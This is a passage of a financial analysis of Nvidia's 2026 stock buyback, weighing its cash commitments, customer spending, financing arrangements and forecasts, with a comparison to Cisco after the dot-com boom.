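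The order of events does not prove that buybacks caused the decline of Intel or IBM. Intel spent about $86 billion on research and capital expenditure in the same three years, more than twice what it spent on buybacks. Its delays came mainly from an overambitious design and the decision to keep using older equipment for printing circuits, and more money might not have fixed either problem. At IBM, a lack of growth could easily have led to the buybacks, rather than the reverse. Critics pick these two companies because they declined, but Apple and Microsoft also bought back enormous amounts of stock and prospered.

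The defense of buybacks is stronger for IBM than for Intel. If IBM had few good projects, its shareholders were better off with the cash. Intel later needed tens of billions of dollars for new factories, and the shares it had bought at around $50 fell to about $20 by the end of 2024. By May 2026, however, Axios was calling Intel one of the "red-hot" chip stocks, and Nvidia was trading at a steep discount to it.

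Nvidia doesn't build its own factories, so it is unlikely to need cash for them as Intel did. It would make a similar mistake if it bought back shares at the top of the AI boom and then ran short of cash to pay its suppliers.

### Huang's resignation and the fall in the shares

Nvidia's shares set a record in October 2026 and had fallen 27% from it by 11 November, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes with swings for Nvidia and oil prices* (2026). At first investors worried about high prices across the AI industry. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) reported that the main index of chip stocks fell 15.7% in the eight trading sessions to 16 October.

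The later part of the fall had more to do with Huang. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reported that he resigned on 12 November during an investigation into his affair with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. The shares opened 14% lower that day but closed down 4.34% at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). That was about 27% below their close on the day of the buyback announcement. The company had lost roughly $1.5 trillion of market value in six and a half weeks, far more than it gained on 28 September.

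The resignation also shows that rival companies can be a misleading benchmark. The S&P 500 fell 0.35% on 12 November, so Nvidia's abnormal return against the index was about −4 percentage points. Against AMD, which rose 5.86%, it was about −10 points. But AMD rose partly because investors hoped it would benefit from Nvidia's troubles, so the AMD comparison counts some of the same news twice.

A lower share price could reflect doubts about Nvidia's leadership, the AI industry or Nvidia's future share of sales, and the price alone doesn't show which. The fall therefore doesn't show that the board was wrong to be confident about cash. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that customers would switch to other companies' chips if Nvidia's were no longer the best, but that "the demand for the chips is not going down". Five days later, Nvidia reported that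 its revenue had doubled over the year.

The fall in the share price also doesn't settle whether the shares were cheap in September. If analysts' forecasts had stayed the same, the multiple would have dropped from 16.5 to about 12. Either the shares had become an even better bargain or investors had stopped believing the forecasts. Nvidia's four-year return after the announcement, the measure Ikenberry and his colleagues used for their sample, will reflect Huang's affair as well as the buyback, and a single company's return can't average out the effects of unrelated events as a large sample can.

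At $166.19 a share, the $227.3 billion that Nvidia had left for buybacks would buy about 5.7% of the company, compared with 4.1% at $230. A board that thought the shares were cheap in September should have wanted to buy faster in November. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2027 will show how much it bought that month, but a pause wouldn't necessarily mean the board had changed its mind about the price. A company generally can't buy its own shares while it knows something important that investors don't, and Nvidia may well have been in that position while its board was investigating its chief executive.

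## Contracts and customer budgets: whether the cash will last

More than half of Nvidia's revenue comes from the capital budgets of a few very large companies. Much of the rest comes from businesses that cannot fully pay for their own growth, and Nvidia has started investing in some of them and backing their obligations.

### Customers who cut their own buybacks

Like Alphabet, which Hoffman contrasted with Nvidia, other large customers have cut their buybacks. Amazon last bought its own shares in 2022, and Meta bought none in the last quarter of 2025. The table compares 2025 with 2021, before the AI boom, using the companies' filings. Microsoft's financial years end in June and Oracle's in May.

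| Company | Buybacks, 2021 | Buybacks, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2021 | Capital expenditure, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $50.3 billion | $45.7 billion | $24.6 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Meta | $44.5 billion | $26.3 billion | $18.6 billion | $69.7 billion |
| Microsoft | $27.4 billion | $18.4 billion | $20.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Amazon | none | none | $61.1 billion | $131.8 billion |
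| Oracle | $20.9 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Total | $143 billion | $91 billion | $127 billion | $379 billion |

The five companies cut buybacks by $52 billion and raised capital expenditure by $252 billion, so the savings could have paid for only about a fifth of the increase. Higher earnings and borrowing paid for the rest.

Capital expenditure has risen much further since. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress put it at nearly $800 billion in 2026 for the five largest hyperscalers, and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Even if all five companies in the table bought back nothing in 2026, the $143 billion saved would again cover about a fifth of the increase since 2021. Hyperscalers provide just over half of Nvidia's revenue, so by this estimate about a tenth of the cash Nvidia spends on its shares is money its customers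 used to pay their own shareholders.

The share is much larger if those customers' 2025 buybacks are compared with what they could have spent. Their combined cash from operations doubled from $288 billion in 2021 to $577 billion in 2025. They spent half of their 2021 cash on buybacks. At the same proportion, they would have spent about $287 billion in 2025. They spent $196 billion less, a gap equal to more than three quarters of the rise in capital expenditure. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because some of the extra cash came from selling AI services that needed the new data centers.

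Reuters reported that buybacks fell about 50% from July to 23 September 2026. This figure is harder to interpret than the annual ones because it depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. If buybacks fell from the same weeks of 2025, companies really did cut back, but a fall from the spring could be partly seasonal, since many companies stop buying in September, shortly before their quarter ends.

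Once the hyperscalers have stopped their buybacks, they can't free up more cash that way. The $1.3 trillion that Kress expects them to spend in 2027 is more than twice the cash the five companies generated in 2025, so they will need much higher earnings or a lot more debt. They already began borrowing heavily in 2025, when Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September and Meta sold $30 billion in October.

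Kress also cited an industry backlog of more than $2 trillion in cloud services that customers have agreed to buy but not yet received. The value of those contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog.

### Other claims on the cash

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers, landlords and lenders are much larger than its buyback authorization. The table lists the main commitments as of October 2026 and two other uses of cash.

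| Claim | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | $390 billion | As suppliers deliver, whether or not Nvidia has buyers |
| Guarantees | $118 billion | If the company Nvidia has backed doesn't pay |
| Data center leases and cloud services | $102 billion | As rent and fees fall due, in some cases for 20 years |
| Stakes in AI companies | Varies | When Nvidia buys more shares |
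| Purchase of Hugging Face | One payment | When the deal closes |

Commentators add up these commitments in different ways. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers, although the first three rows come to $610 billion. The investor Tunguz (2026) counted $581 billion in August, but that included $101 billion of stakes Nvidia already held. Nvidia has already spent cash on those stakes and could recover some by selling them. No single total is very informative, because Nvidia will certainly pay some of these sums and may never pay others.

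The supply commitments are the largest item and have grown fastest. They rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, and Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying the increase was mainly for memory. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a figure equal to the whole increase. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress told analysts in November the supply agreements run through the end of the decade. In August she had said that the largest amounts fall in the first three years.

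If sales keep growing, these commitments are ordinary production costs agreed in advance. At the revenue Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, $390 billion would cover a little under two years of production costs. If sales fall, Nvidia still has to take the parts or pay to get out of the contracts. For example, after the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip designed for China, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the April 2025 quarter for unsold stock and parts it had agreed to buy.

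The guarantees depend heavily on one customer. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* describes credit support of up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. If that amount hasn't changed, it makes up nearly nine tenths of October's $118 billion. Nvidia secured the land, power and buildings there through a partnership with SoftBank's energy business, and OpenAI is to use the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. The guarantee would cost Nvidia nothing unless OpenAI failed to pay its bills, in which case Nvidia would have to pay on its behalf and look for another tenant.

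The leases and cloud agreements are more predictable. Nvidia uses this capacity for its own research, including designing chips and training its open AI models, and rents some of it from companies that buy its chips. Some leases don't start until fiscal 2033, according to Jon Peddie Research. These costs will continue long after the buyback is due to end, but only a small part of the $102 billion is likely to use cash that could otherwise fund the buyback.

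Investors valued Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models, at $4.5 billion in 2023. Even at ten times that value, buying it would cost Nvidia about as much as one quarter of buybacks at the pace needed to finish on time. If Nvidia paid in shares instead of cash, issuing them would undo part of the buyback.

Nvidia should spend most of the $235 billion by January 2028 if it keeps to its timetable. Many of the guarantees and leases will last far longer, so they threaten the cash Nvidia will have after the buyback more than they threaten the buyback itself. Nvidia's savings, minus its debt, are too small to help much in a bad year.

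### The charge of circular financing

Critics say Nvidia is paying for some of its own sales. Suppose it invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia's free cash flow doesn't count the investment, so it rises by $7.5 billion before tax. But Nvidia ends up with $2.5 billion less cash and a stake that may or may not be worth $10 billion.

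In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia invested $35.2 billion in other companies, net of stakes it sold. If those companies had spent all of that on Nvidia chips, the gross profit would have been about $26 billion, more than a third of the half-year's free cash flow. The real share must be lower, because AI companies also pay salaries and buy other things, and some of the companies Nvidia invests in don't buy its chips.

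Sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the April quarter to the July quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25%. Tunguz also links the second group's growth to Nvidia's easier payment terms, which helped cause the jump in unpaid bills that quarter. Kress gave a different explanation on the August call, saying Nvidia had extended payment terms for large orders, shipped over several quarters, from certain investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. If she is right, Nvidia will probably collect the money, but the longer terms still delay cash it could spend on its shares.

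Kress also argued that the leading AI labs have plenty of customers but lack the credit history to finance data centers alone. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said of Nvidia's support, but she expected the labs to become the largest technology companies in history and Nvidia's investments to earn excellent returns. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the labs, which she called a small fraction of its expected free cash flow over the same period. Nvidia's free cash flow from the start of fiscal 2026 to July 2026 was about $167 billion, and $50 billion is 30% of that. The share would be smaller if she was also counting cash that Nvidia hadn't yet earned.

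Much of the other money is meant to come from outside. Six large financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, had agreed to set up financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Their involvement would be some evidence that the projects are sound, but weaker evidence where Nvidia has promised to cover the losses.

Nvidia has also introduced new terms for neoclouds. Lenders usually want a neocloud to sign a long contract for all its capacity before they will finance a data center. Nvidia now promises to pay for part of the capacity if necessary, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue. In return, Nvidia gets a share of revenue above that minimum.

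Suppose the minimum is $60 million a year and Nvidia's share above it is 20%. If the neocloud takes in $90 million, Nvidia receives $6 million. If it takes in $40 million, Nvidia has to pay $20 million. Kress said Nvidia isn't making loans and gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. That is true while demand is strong, but if demand for computing collapsed, Nvidia would have to cover the shortfall just as its own chip sales were falling.

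Nvidia says its risk is limited because another customer could use the same chips. A single neocloud's failure probably wouldn't matter much, since Nvidia reports that its chips are fully used in every cloud it supplies. If many customers failed together, there would be more spare chips and fewer companies wanting them. New products also reduce the value of old ones. On the same call, Kress said Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems cut the cost of producing a token (a small piece of text) to one thirty-fifth of the previous generation's. Older chips still work, but their owners may have to rent them out for much less.

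Kress expects the AI labs that Nvidia will support with its balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the coming year. That would be about $185 billion of sales, based on the fiscal 2028 revenue forecast. The support therefore matters to Nvidia's growth, as critics say, but most of the company's expected sales don't depend on it directly.

### The forecast for fiscal 2028

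In August, Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, to $100 billion more than analysts expected (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Kress raised the growth forecast to 75% in November despite Huang's resignation (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Fiscal 2027 revenue would be about $424 billion, based on the first three quarters and the outlook for the January quarter. Growth of 75% would take that to about $740 billion.

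Nvidia says supply limits the forecast, and that its customers' own plans imply growth of about 100%. It also has some specific commitments, including a plan by Amazon's cloud business to install another 2 million Nvidia chips by the middle of 2028. But customers' plans are weaker evidence than orders, and even orders can overstate demand during a shortage, because a customer who fears getting half of what it needs has a reason to order twice as much or to order from several suppliers.

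The forecast fits the hyperscalers' budgets fairly well. Nvidia's sales to them should come to about $220 billion in fiscal 2027, about 27% of the $800 billion in capital expenditure that Kress cited for 2026. If they provide half of data center revenue in fiscal 2028, their purchases will be about $345 billion, still roughly 27% of the $1.3 trillion expected in 2027. Nvidia can therefore meet the forecast without a bigger share of their spending if they spend as much as Kress expects.

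The other half of data center sales, from customers beyond the hyperscalers, is less certain. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) treats the breadth of this group as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble. To reach the same $345 billion, sales to this group would have to double in a year. The group includes manufacturers, banks and government-backed projects, but also neoclouds and startups that depend on outside money. It also depends partly on the hyperscalers, since some of its growth, according to Kress, came from hyperscalers renting extra capacity from neoclouds.

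OpenAI is the clearest example of a customer that can't yet pay for its own growth. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. It needs money from investors and lenders as well as users to fund its orders. OpenAI is also designing its own chip, Jalapeño. When the analyst Vivek Arya asked in August why Nvidia was funding companies that want to compete with it, Huang replied that their chips do a narrower job and that the labs would remain customers for a long time.

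Nvidia also depends on a few direct customers for much of its revenue. Four of them each accounted for 11% to 13%, or about half in total. Direct customers can be manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these four may not be the companies that end up using the chips. Their shares of revenue are a better guide to who owes Nvidia money than to where demand for AI comes from. A payment problem or production delay at one of them could still push billions of dollars of cash into a later quarter.

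Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its outlook for the January quarter, according to TechPowerUp's copy, which reduces the risk that export limits pose to the forecast. But 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) lists new American export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia after its November results. Those rules require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, so they can also affect sales to neoclouds outside China.

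Each dollar of revenue will also produce slightly less cash than before. In August, Kress expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, down from about 75%, because memory has become so expensive. Nvidia is raising its prices to limit the decline, so some of the forecast growth comes from higher prices rather than more chips. On $740 billion of revenue, each percentage point of margin equals $7.4 billion of gross profit.

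A rough calculation shows how much Nvidia must grow to fund the buyback. Suppose it buys $45 billion of shares in the January quarter, leaving about $182 billion for fiscal 2028. The dividend and taxes on employees' shares add about $33 billion, for a total of $215 billion. Suppose also that gross margin is 72.5%, operating expenses are $55 billion, and 60% of operating income becomes free cash flow, as it did in the first half of fiscal 2027.

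| Fiscal 2028 uses of cash | Cash needed | Revenue needed | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buybacks, dividends and employee share taxes | $215 billion | $570 billion | 35% |
| The same, plus new stakes at the first-half pace | $285 billion | $731 billion | 73% |

Nvidia could thus miss its forecast by a wide margin and still finish the buyback from its own cash flow, as long as it invested much less in other companies. If it wants to do both without borrowing, it needs almost exactly the growth it has forecast. (The first figure may be too high, because slower growth would probably free some cash.)

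### Cisco after the internet boom

The usual historical warning is Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that directs internet traffic. It was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. The figures below come from its annual reports, for fiscal years ending in late July.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Cash from operations | Spent on repurchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $12.2 billion | $4.4 billion | none |
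| 2000 | $18.9 billion | $6.1 billion | none |
| 2001 | $22.3 billion | $6.4 billion | none |
| 2002 | $18.9 billion | $6.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2003 | $18.9 billion | $5.2 billion | $6.0 billion |

Cisco's boom ended more suddenly than the annual figures show. In late 2000, its managers were still forecasting growth of 50% or more for the fiscal year. Revenue then fell 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion in the three months to January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next three. Parts had been scarce during the boom, so Cisco had ordered far ahead, and some of its customers had ordered more than they needed. Cisco took a charge of about $2.2 billion for inventory it didn't expect to sell. Its annual revenue didn't pass the 2001 level until fiscal 2005.

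As Cisco did, Nvidia sells equipment for a construction boom, has trouble getting enough parts, and relies on customers' forecasts to decide how much to order. Some of Cisco's customers were young telecom companies that relied on borrowed money, some of it lent by Cisco. Many went bankrupt, and their used equipment then competed with Cisco's new products.

Nvidia's largest customers are much stronger than those telecom companies were. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon have profitable businesses that don't depend on raising money for AI. The telecom companies had also laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone was using, while Nvidia says its chips are busy everywhere. Investors expect less of Nvidia than they did of Cisco. Nvidia's shares cost about 16.5 times forecast earnings in September 2026, while Cisco's cost more than 100 times at their peak. Cisco's shares had fallen nearly 90% by 2002.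 Nvidia's lower valuation makes a fall that large less likely, but it doesn't keep the company's cash flow from falling.

Cisco's cash from operations rose slightly in fiscal 2002 even though revenue fell 15%, because the company ordered fewer parts and collected old bills. The inventory charge reduced profit more than it reduced that year's cash. A company may therefore still be able to pay shareholders after its orders collapse.

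Nvidia would find it harder to cut its orders. Its $390 billion of supply commitments equal about 92% of its expected fiscal 2027 revenue, while Cisco's inventory charge was only about 10% of its revenue that year. If Nvidia's revenue fell 15% in fiscal 2028, to $360 billion, and its margin stayed at 72%, it would need about $100 billion of supplies. If the commitments were due evenly over three years, it would have to buy $130 billion worth, including $30 billion it couldn't use. After tax and operating expenses, it would have around $140 billion of cash left, well short of the $215 billion in the table above. A slump would probably also lower its prices and require it to pay out on some of the guarantees.

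Cisco started its buyback in September 2001, after the crash. By then it had $18.5 billion of cash and investments and no debt, and it paid around $14 for most of the shares it bought, compared with a peak of about $80. Nvidia is making commitments to suppliers and customers and planning its largest stock purchases during the boom, so it would have less cash to buy shares at low prices in a slump.
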